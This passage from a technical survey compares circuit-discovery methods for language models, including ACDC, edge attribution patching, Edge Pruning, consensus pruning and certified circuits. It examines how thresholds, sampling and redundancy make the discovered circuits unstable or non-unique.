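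Conmy et al., who introduced ACDC, concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed metric they tried, although Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. The advice differs partly because a search uses the metric thousands of times. In one run of an early version of ACDC on IOI, the subgraph's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, while the full model's was 3.55. If the goal is to match the model, then whenever the subgraph is above 3.55, removing a component that raises the logit difference can bring the subgraph closer to the model. ACDC therefore discards components that it would have kept at another point in the run. KL divergence can't overshoot its target in this way because it is never below zero, the value it takes when the subgraph's output distribution matches the model's.

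### Ranking edges by estimated effect

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how fast the metric changes as each activation changes. The score of an edge is

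score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric

This straight-line estimate assumes that the slope at the clean activation stays the same all the way to the corrupted one. The analyst then sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top k, so k replaces τ. Raising k adds edges without removing any, which makes the results easier to follow than ACDC's.

EAP's estimates are rough. In the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). EAP still recovered reference circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric, because the unablated model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

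In the three-edge example, ranking edges by their individual effects would select a poor circuit even if the estimates were perfect. C scores 0.03 and A and B score 0.01 each when they are measured one at a time in the full model. With k = 1, the circuit is therefore {C}, which removes both A and B and worsens the metric by 0.50. ACDC's one-edge circuits, {A} and {B}, worsen it by only 0.04. Measuring edges one at a time cannot reveal that A and B back each other up.

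*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses a different weakness of EAP, which gives an edge a score near zero if the metric is flat at the clean activation, even when corrupting the edge would change the metric a lot. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted prompts' embeddings in several proportions and averages the gradients over the blends, and five blends were enough. KL divergence also works as the metric, because most of the blends differ from the clean prompt. The scores still depend on the sample, and Makou and colleagues cite evidence that gradient-based scores vary a lot between inputs.

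After scoring the edges, the analyst has to select which ones form the circuit, and Hanna and colleagues show that the selection method matters too. The highest-scoring edges may not form a connected circuit. An edge has no effect if it leads into a component with no path to the output, and a component with no incoming edges receives only corrupted input. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit greedily, starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They then delete anything still disconnected.

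On subject–verb agreement, this clean-up deleted every edge of EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, and cut a 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. The circuits stayed completely unfaithful until the 1,000-edge mark, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. That one edge affected faithfulness more than hundreds of others. An EAP circuit for IOI could contain at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built circuit and still have a faithfulness of 0%. High overlap with a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that a search has worked.

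EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all six tasks, although it didn't consistently estimate the measured effects more accurately. Hanna and colleagues found that it agreed better with actual patching about the top 50 or so edges, which were apparently the ones that mattered. This agreement is less useful to an analyst who needs to identify the edges near the cut-off.

### Learning which edges to keep

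Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjusts all the edges together. Each edge gets a mask z between 0 and 1, and passes on a mixture:

z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

Gradient descent adjusts the edge masks while the model's weights stay fixed. It minimises the KL divergence from the full model, plus a penalty that moves the share of removed edges towards a target. After training, the analyst rounds each mask to 0 or 1, for example with a cut-off of 0.5.

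Because the masks change together, this method can in principle detect backups. If the target allows one edge in the example, {A} and {B} are best, with damage of 0.04 each. If it allows two, {A, C} and {B, C} are best. A and B score equally on the objective, so which one is kept would depend on the starting values or random variation in training. Bhaskar and colleagues report that the number of edges and the faithfulness were very consistent across random starting masks, but neither measure shows whether the same edges survived.

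They compared the three methods on IOI with 200 examples from many sentence templates, keeping about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges each time:

| Method | KL divergence from full model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Two of the three circuits had a higher KL divergence than the estimated value of about 0.69 for a circuit that chooses between the two names at random. The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning because it trains on KL divergence directly. The methods were closer on simpler tasks, such as IOI with one template.

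Some researchers combine procedures to save time. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP and then ACDC on what was left. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses attribution patching before Edge Pruning and reports a 46% gain in speed with no loss of faithfulness. But a combination has two cut-offs, and the later procedure can't restore what the earlier one dropped. If a quick ranking discards every edge that scores below 0.02, it removes both A and B, and the slower search starts from a graph that can no longer produce the behaviour.

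### Pruning an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. It then draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes include these features, and each edge's weight is the direct effect of one node on another. Because the graph describes the replacement model, using the transcoder is a major choice that the analyst makes before pruning begins.

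Analysts usually prune such graphs by cumulative influence. They rank the nodes or edges by influence and keep the strongest until these account for a chosen share of the total, with separate thresholds for nodes and edges. If four edges have influences of 50, 30, 15 and 5, a threshold of 0.8 keeps two and a threshold of 0.95 keeps three. Whether an edge is kept therefore depends on its own weight and on how strong the other edges are on that prompt.

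Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measures how much these settings matter. The method prunes one attribution graph under many settings, each of which produces a "view", and gives every edge an inclusion frequency:

s(e) = number of views that contain e ÷ number of views

Edges that appear in every view form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls an edge contingent if it appears in at least half of the views but not all, and noise if it appears in fewer than half. The extra pruning adds about 5.5% to the running time.

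The settings must not be nested, meaning that no view should automatically contain another. In the three-edge example, if the analyst always visits A first, ACDC's three thresholds give {A, B, C}, {B, C} and {B}. Each contains the next, so the consensus is just the result at the highest threshold, {B}. Parekh found the same when pruning with three nested settings, where the consensus matched a single view on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. To avoid this, Parekh paired a strict node setting with a loose edge setting and the reverse. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single view on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the 20 Llama prompts.

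Across those nine settings, two pruned versions of the same graph had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama, meaning that they shared about a third of their combined edges. The model, prompt, metric and edge weights were identical within each pair, so the differences came only from the pruning settings.

Parekh reports that the consensus was about 40 times smaller than the union of all views. Edge counts in an appendix fit this ratio, with 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, appearing in every view. Of the union's edges, 73% were noise. These counts came from three nested settings, however, so their factor of 40 compares the strictest setting with the loosest and doesn't measure agreement between independent choices.

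Activation patching gives better evidence that the consensus matters. On 20 prompts, Parekh copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. The shift averaged 19.4, compared with 6.8 for equally many random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in the union. The consensus nodes clearly affect the logits, but the contingent and noise edges connect other nodes that account for a good part of the effect.

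The consensus also depends on which settings the analyst includes. Parekh compared the consensus with an equal number of random edges from the union, measuring each set's share of total edge weight. On Gemma, the consensus had the larger share on 37 of 50 prompts with nine non-nested settings, but on only 20 of 50 with five. Parekh acknowledges that an inclusion frequency depends on the chosen family of settings, and that the tests cover only models with 1–2 billion parameters and short factual prompts.

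Consensus can also fail when it covers different search orders as well as different thresholds. At τ = 0.02, ACDC returns {B, C} or {A, C}, and the only edge in both is C. Keeping only C causes damage of 0.50. The consensus keeps the edge that matters least and drops both A and B, the pair that produces the behaviour, because each circuit needs only one of them. *CIRCUS* prunes a graph with fixed weights and has no search order, so it avoids this exact case. Anyone who takes the consensus of repeated searches, or of circuits from different prompts, should test whether the result still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated.

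### Scoring all sizes at once

Another response is to stop choosing a threshold. Mueller and colleagues didn't want the cut-off to decide which search method won on their *MIB* benchmark. They have each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to 100%, and measure the faithfulness f of each. Here f is 0 for a circuit with everything ablated and 1 for a circuit with the same logit difference as the full model. Two scores summarise the curve:

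CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Cₖ is the circuit containing a proportion k of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for methods whose circuits behave like the full model, and its best value is 0. To compare different kinds of circuit, Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges.

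On CMD, EAP-IG did best on average. For IOI in Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.02, while exact patching, which measures each edge's effect exactly, scored 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples, and because it scores each edge separately and so may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later tested RelP, which changes how gradients pass through the model, on five tasks in Llama 3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

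These scores are useful for choosing a search method, but they don't identify a circuit, and they give little weight to the circuit sizes that people study. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in CodeLlama-13B with under 0.04%, which is below the smallest size on the benchmark's scale. The integral runs over the proportion of edges, so circuits with more than 10% of the edges determine 90% of the score, and circuits with less than 1% determine under 1% of it. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 1% and exactly 1 from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.014 by the benchmark's formula. That is better than any method in the original table for IOI in GPT-2 small, where the lowest CMD was 0.02.

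Papers also disagree about whether CMD rewards finding components that lower the right answer's score. Mueller and colleagues intend it to, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) likewise recommends CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method which correctly ranks score-lowering components highly will include them early, get a low f and be penalised.

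A small example suggests that the objection has some merit. Suppose three components add +4, +3 and −3 to the logit difference, for a total of 4. The +4 component alone gives f = 1. Adding the −3 component next gives 0.25, while adding the +3 component next instead gives 1.75. Both are 0.75 away from 1, so CMD is no better for the method that finds the harmful component sooner, and CPR is better for the method that leaves it until last.

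### Proving that a circuit is minimal

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) keep the cut-off but try to prove what a circuit does under it. They use neural network verifiers, which are programs that can prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous region, not just for sampled inputs. They join the circuit to a copy of the full model and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance δ.

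A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the model's for every input in small regions around the reference inputs, while the components outside the circuit keep one fixed set of replacement values. A circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within δ of the model's on each reference input for every set of replacement values that the model could produce from inputs in a chosen region. Patching robustness partly answers the objection that a circuit may depend on one particular set of replacement values, but only for values from that region.

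Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", which they illustrate with a model that has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The model outputs the XOR of its components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so two equal components cancel. Component v₁ computes x₂, v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the model outputs x₂.

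| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

All four examples reproduce the model exactly on every possible input. The circuits {v₂, v₄} and {v₁} share no components, although neither contains a redundant component.

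A greedy search that goes through the components once, as ACDC does, has only the weakest guarantee, which is that it visits a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed yields a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the model's size. Stronger guarantees require what Hadad and colleagues call circuit monotonicity, roughly that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The XOR model violates this condition because {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. Language models with components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, may well violate it too.

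In experiments on standard vision models, circuits from ordinary sampling-based methods lost their faithfulness under extremely small changes to the input, while the new method could certify its circuits over whole regions of inputs. The equivalent region for text isn't obvious. A slightly altered token embedding usually corresponds to no word, and a new prompt may be far from every prompt the analyst certified.

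A proof of minimality also depends on a tolerance that the analyst chooses. In the three-edge example, if a circuit counts as faithful when its total damage is at most 0.02, then {A, C} and {B, C} are both cardinally minimal, the strongest of the four kinds of minimality. Two analysts could therefore report different circuits and each prove that no smaller one is faithful. Raising the limit to 0.05 makes {A} and {B} the smallest faithful circuits, while lowering it to 0.005 leaves only the circuit with all three edges.

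## Measuring how far the boundary moves

Analysts usually publish one circuit, found with one set of prompts and one set of settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat that circuit as an estimate, which needs a margin of error just as an opinion poll result does.

For an edge e, a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, let S(e, x, x′) be the change in the metric when e carries its activation from x′ during a run on x. The analyst wants the average over all the prompt pairs that make up the task:

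μ(e) = E[ S(e, x, x′) ]

In practice the analyst averages over a sample of pairs and then applies a selection rule, such as a threshold, to the averages. Two analysts who study the same behaviour in the same model can therefore get different circuits for three reasons:

- Sampling. They used different prompts from the same task. This difference shrinks as they add prompts.
- Method. They used different replacement values, metrics, scoring methods or thresholds. More prompts won't help. Agreeing on the settings removes the difference but doesn't show that the settings are right.
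- Non-identifiability. Several circuits meet the criterion equally well, so even unlimited prompts and an agreed criterion can't single one out.

In the earlier example with edges A, B and C, the circuits {A, C} and {B, C} each do damage of 0.01, and testing more prompts would not separate them. A search that always visits A first returns {B, C} every time, so runs can agree perfectly even when another circuit does equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that some disagreement between runs may come from small samples or rough approximations, which analysts could improve, so disagreement alone doesn't prove non-identifiability.

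### Reading the Jaccard index

Two 100-edge circuits that share 50 edges have a Jaccard index of 0.33, even though each contains half of the other. A 50-edge circuit inside a 100-edge one scores only 0.5. The index cannot exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's, so a low score may mean only that one analyst used a stricter cut-off.

For circuits of equal size, the index converts into a share of edges:

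| Jaccard index | Share of each circuit's edges found in the other |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.56 | 72% |
| 0.80 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 95% |

Random circuits score close to 0, so almost any real pair beats chance. Circuits for other tasks are a better baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks across six tasks and five models. In its experiments, two circuits had more in common if they came from the same method than if they described the same task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, because they contained largely the same MLP blocks. For the same task, EAP-IG circuits had an index of only 0.23 with circuits from another scoring method, RelP.

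The index also depends on how finely the analyst divides the model. The same study found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then measured what share of each circuit's components appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for individual MLP neurons.

### How much an edge's effect varies

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much each edge's score S varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small on the IOI and later-year tasks. They computed S exactly by patching every edge on each prompt. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, was often near 0.5 for these exact scores and often above 1 for the EAP approximation.

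These figures describe single prompts, and averaging over many prompts reduces the variation. Suppose an edge has a true average effect of 0.022 and the cut-off is 0.020. With 100 prompts and a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.5 × 0.022 ÷ √100 = 0.0011, and the edge would fall below the cut-off in about 3% of samples. With a coefficient of 1, it would do so in about 18%. An edge with an average effect of 0.05 would stay in the circuit in either case. How much the whole circuit changes therefore depends on how many edges have average effects near the cut-off.

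Some of the variation also reflects real differences between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examines a separate GPT-2 small circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, and their circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. An average over both groups mixes two sets of edges, and the mixture depends on the share of each template in the sample. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports smaller differences between circuits for variants of one task. When each circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges, the average overlap indices were between 0.30 and 0.66.

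### Resampling the prompts

To see how the variation affects finished circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from a dataset, allowing repeats, to make 100 new datasets, and ran the EAP-IG search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The average index between pairs of circuits was:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
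|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
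| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect scores for agreement in GPT-2 small come from single-edge circuits, and without them the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. The paraphrase average excludes agreement entirely. Across the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset, so it is odd that it gives the lowest figures. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism persists when the prompts change, even though individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise. But the circuits also differed in quality. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. The datasets probably differed in more than how the researchers drew them, so the comparison between columns is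 weak evidence. It is also unclear whether we can learn much about the stability of good circuits from ones that disagree with the model on two-thirds of prompts.

Better scoring can remove part of the sampling variation. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each blend of the clean and corrupted prompts, although an activation may change much more between some blends than others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* presents CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves. In a small counterexample, equal weighting ranks a component with a true effect of 2/3 above one with a true effect of 1, while CEAP ranks them correctly. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much as EAP-IG circuits or more, and were about as faithful.

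Another option is to use the bootstrap inside the search. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) scores each edge on T resampled datasets and keeps it only if a confidence interval around its mean score lies entirely beyond a cut-off:

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation ÷ √T)

This filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across resampled datasets already estimates the uncertainty of an edge's average score. Dividing it by √T makes the interval ten times narrower when T is 100, and more resampling narrows it further without adding any data.

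### Changing the method

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the settings. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they tested seven configurations, which differed in how they estimated edge scores, whether they combined scores by sum or median, and whether they replaced the values of removed edges with a mean or with values from the corrupted prompt. They compared the circuit from each configuration with the median circuit of the seven. The numbers of shared edges below are calculated from the circuit sizes and the indices.

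| Scoring, combination, replacement | Later year: edges | Shared | Index | IOI: edges | Shared | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 3 | 2 | 0.286 |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, corrupted | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 12 | 2 | 0.125 |
| EAP-IG, median, corrupted | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 6 | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, sum, mean | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 7 | 2 | 0.182 |
| EAP-IG, sum, mean at each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 6 | 6 | 1.000 |
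| EAP-IG, sum, corrupted | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 7 | 2 | 0.182 |
| Gradients at the two end points, sum, corrupted | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 9 | 1 | 0.071 |

For the later-year task, the median circuit has 28 edges. Switching its replacement value from a mean to the corrupted prompt removed 12 edges and added none, yet the index is only 0.571. Also switching from sum to median gave a 10-edge circuit that shares 3 edges with the original, for an index of 0.086. The 16 edges left after the first switch are all in the original circuit, so they include at most 3 of the 10 edges. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how the analyst combines the scores.

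The IOI figures are less informative, though they look just as extreme. These circuits have only 3 to 12 edges, so one edge can change the index a lot. The score of 0.071 is one shared edge out of 14, and a second shared edge would have raised it to 0.154. All seven circuits also gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. In the base Llama-3.2-1B model, a 448-edge IOI circuit contains all seven edges of a median circuit but scored only 0.016 against it.

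Another experiment varied several settings at once for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, producing 330 circuits. Only a few edges appeared in more than 80% of them. The most common, from MLP block 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Together, though, the circuits contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Even random circuits of ten edges each would together have contained about 3,100, so the methods largely agree on excluding the other 98.6% of edges, although they disagree about which of the 464 to keep.

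Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of the corruption in GPT-2 small by adding Gaussian noise to the token embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. Both circuit error and overlap changed with the amplitude. Agreement between circuits was most uneven at an amplitude of about 0.2, where the coefficient of variation of the Jaccard index peaked. They stress that changing the amplitude changes the question, because the components that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that respond to a large one. This part of the variation is therefore not simply error. If an analyst reports only one amplitude, readers cannot tell whether the circuit is specific to it.

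### Reporting stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error under bootstrap resampling. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They also want researchers to justify their settings, test alternatives, vary the corruption and say when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

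Only one of the eight combinations of task and model in the bootstrap experiment meets the proposed standard, and its circuit has a single edge. The standard does not depend on circuit size. A useless method that returns the same edges for every task would also meet it, so the standard works only alongside a test of faithfulness.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their study covers EAP and its variants on three simple language tasks, and the exact measurements cover only GPT-2 small. They expect the problem to extend to other methods, since any search has to average scores over a finite sample and then decide whether to keep each edge. Parekh's pruning settings, for example, gave Jaccard indices of about a third with no change of data. The index also counts every edge equally, so it could be low because minor edges vary while the important ones stay the same.

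In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits with partly different edges produced nearly the same steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Two samples of sycophancy prompts in Gemma-2-2B gave circuits with an edge index of 0.58, but the steering vectors computed from them had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors average over many of a circuit's features, so the exact choice of edges has little effect on them.

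When two circuits overlap little, one can also fail on the other's prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* compares the circuits for two agreement prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164, for an index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, but the first prompt's circuit gave the wrong form 0.22 more. On the first prompt, the second prompt's circuit still gave the correct form 0.26 more, compared with 0.35 for the full model. The index is the same in both directions, so it can't show which circuit will fail on the other's prompt.

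### Certifying a circuit against changes in the data

*Certified Circuits* deals with instability by leaving out any component whose membership depends too much on the sample. The procedure works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on what is left and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Include a component if the results show that the search selects it with probability above a confidence threshold c. Exclude it if they show that the search rejects it with probability above c. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

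The guarantee rests on a simple argument. If somebody edits r examples, a random subsample omits all of them with probability pʳ, and the search then gets the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's selection probability by at most 1 − pʳ. In the image experiments, p is 0.6 and c is 0.95. One edit can lower a probability of 0.95 to no less than 0.55, so the search would still select the component in most subsamples. Two edits could lower it to 0.31. The guarantee therefore covers one edit, where an edit means adding, removing or replacing an example. In general it covers

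r = log(1.5 − c) ÷ log p, rounded down

with 99.9% confidence that the 1,000 runs haven't misjudged the probabilities.

The theorem states that a certified component keeps its status after up to r edits, but the proof shows only that the majority vote on the component stays the same. The published circuit can therefore change within the certified radius. For example, one edit could lower a component's selection probability from 0.96 to 0.56. The component would keep its majority, but a new run of the procedure would abstain on it and leave it out of the circuit. An abstained component at 0.94 could also rise above 0.95 and enter the circuit.

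The guarantee also covers only changes in the data. A search that always visits A first would certify {B, C}, even though {A, C} works equally well. A different metric or replacement value could produce a different certified circuit.

The language experiments certify up to 59 edits, but they reach this large radius by running the search on almost no data. They use 100 prompts and a deletion probability of up to 0.99. With independent deletions at that rate, a subsample contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsamples are empty. A subsample misses all 59 edited prompts 55% of the time, and two-thirds of the subsamples that miss them are empty.

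*Certified Circuits* compares certified circuits with ordinary ones from the same search, for the image classifier ResNet-101 and for GPT-2 small. Size is the share of the model's components or edges that the circuit keeps when its accuracy is highest. In the shifted tests, circuits found on ordinary data were run on a different kind of data.

| Test | Accuracy: full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size: ordinary | Certified |
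|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 70% | 33.6% |
| Shifted: photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 40% | 34.2% |
| Shifted: unusual settings and poses | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 40% | 26.9% |
| Shifted: blurred photographs | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 70% | 41.6% |
| Shifted: unfamiliar kinds of object | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 70% | 41.7% |
| IOI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% | 12.9% |
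| IOI, longer prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Later year | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4% | 1.0% |
| Shifted: IOI with distractors | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 80% | 48.7% |
| Shifted: longer IOI with distractors | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 30% | 29.7% |
| Shifted: later year with distractors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4% | 0.8% |

The certified circuits are smaller in every row and at least as accurate. Part of the benefit comes from combining many runs, but in the image tests certified circuits also clearly outperformed a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs. The gains depend on the model. For the image transformer ViT-B/16, peak accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points.

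High accuracy in the image tests does not show that a circuit is faithful to the full model. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full model is right only 7% of the time, so a circuit that is right 94% of the time is not reproducing the model's behaviour. Each image circuit is also tested only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. The ordinary ImageNet test uses the same pictures that were used to find the circuits.

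Certified image circuits were very consistent across random seeds, with an average index of 0.973 over 40 runs. But those runs used the same pictures and changed only the random deletions, so the figure isn't comparable with the bootstrap results from Méloux and colleagues.

The language tests are more informative about faithfulness, because the full model is nearly always right in most of them and the researchers tested the circuits on new prompts. In these tests, the researchers could often drop more than half of an ordinary circuit's edges without losing accuracy, but the remaining circuits can still be large. For IOI, the best certified circuit has about 4,200 edges on ordinary prompts and about 15,800 on prompts with distractors.

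## Deciding whether different circuits are different mechanisms

A mechanism here means the computation that a model performs when nobody interferes with it. Two analyses of one behaviour can return different sets of edges because the search is noisy, because several sets reproduce the behaviour equally well, or because the model contains separate mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour. Makou and colleagues distinguish these cases, and only the last is a fact about how the model works.

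### Backups and self-repair

The backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit are the best-known redundant components in a language model. Wang and colleagues suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

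They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and resampled one layer's output at a time. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose their input from the ablated layer.

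Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Suppose a layer adds 10 to the right answer's logit, but when the layer is ablated, the rest of the model makes up for 7 of that. Ablation then lowers the logit by only 3. With a cut-off of 5, the layer is part of the circuit if we measure its direct effect, but not if we measure the total effect of ablating it. The two differ because the total effect includes the rest of the model's compensation, while the direct effect is only what the layer itself contributes in the intact model.

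Some of this repair doesn't involve a spare component. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name mover heads. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, this head lowers that token's score. If an analyst removes the heads that copy "Mary", this head suppresses "Mary" less, so the damage looks smaller. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to copy suppression.

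Once a search has removed thousands of edges, it is measuring a model in which other components have partly compensated for the missing edges. It may then keep a backup component and discard the main one, even if the intact model always relies on the main one.

### Every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list all the working circuits in a language model, but in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did so for a small network trained to compute XOR. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every subgraph with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

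They then asked which logic gate each neuron in these circuits computes. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If the analyst counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only activations above 1.5 count as "on", it computes AND. Both interpretations fit the activations perfectly. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

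Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A match was perfect if the algorithm exactly predicted how the output changed when they intervened on those neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network. The median network had 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

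These counts treat two subgraphs as different even if they differ by a single edge, so the 85 circuits may not be 85 distinct explanations of the network. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so few inputs could rule out an explanation. Language tasks have far more prompts that could rule circuits out, but language models also have far more subgraphs to consider. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

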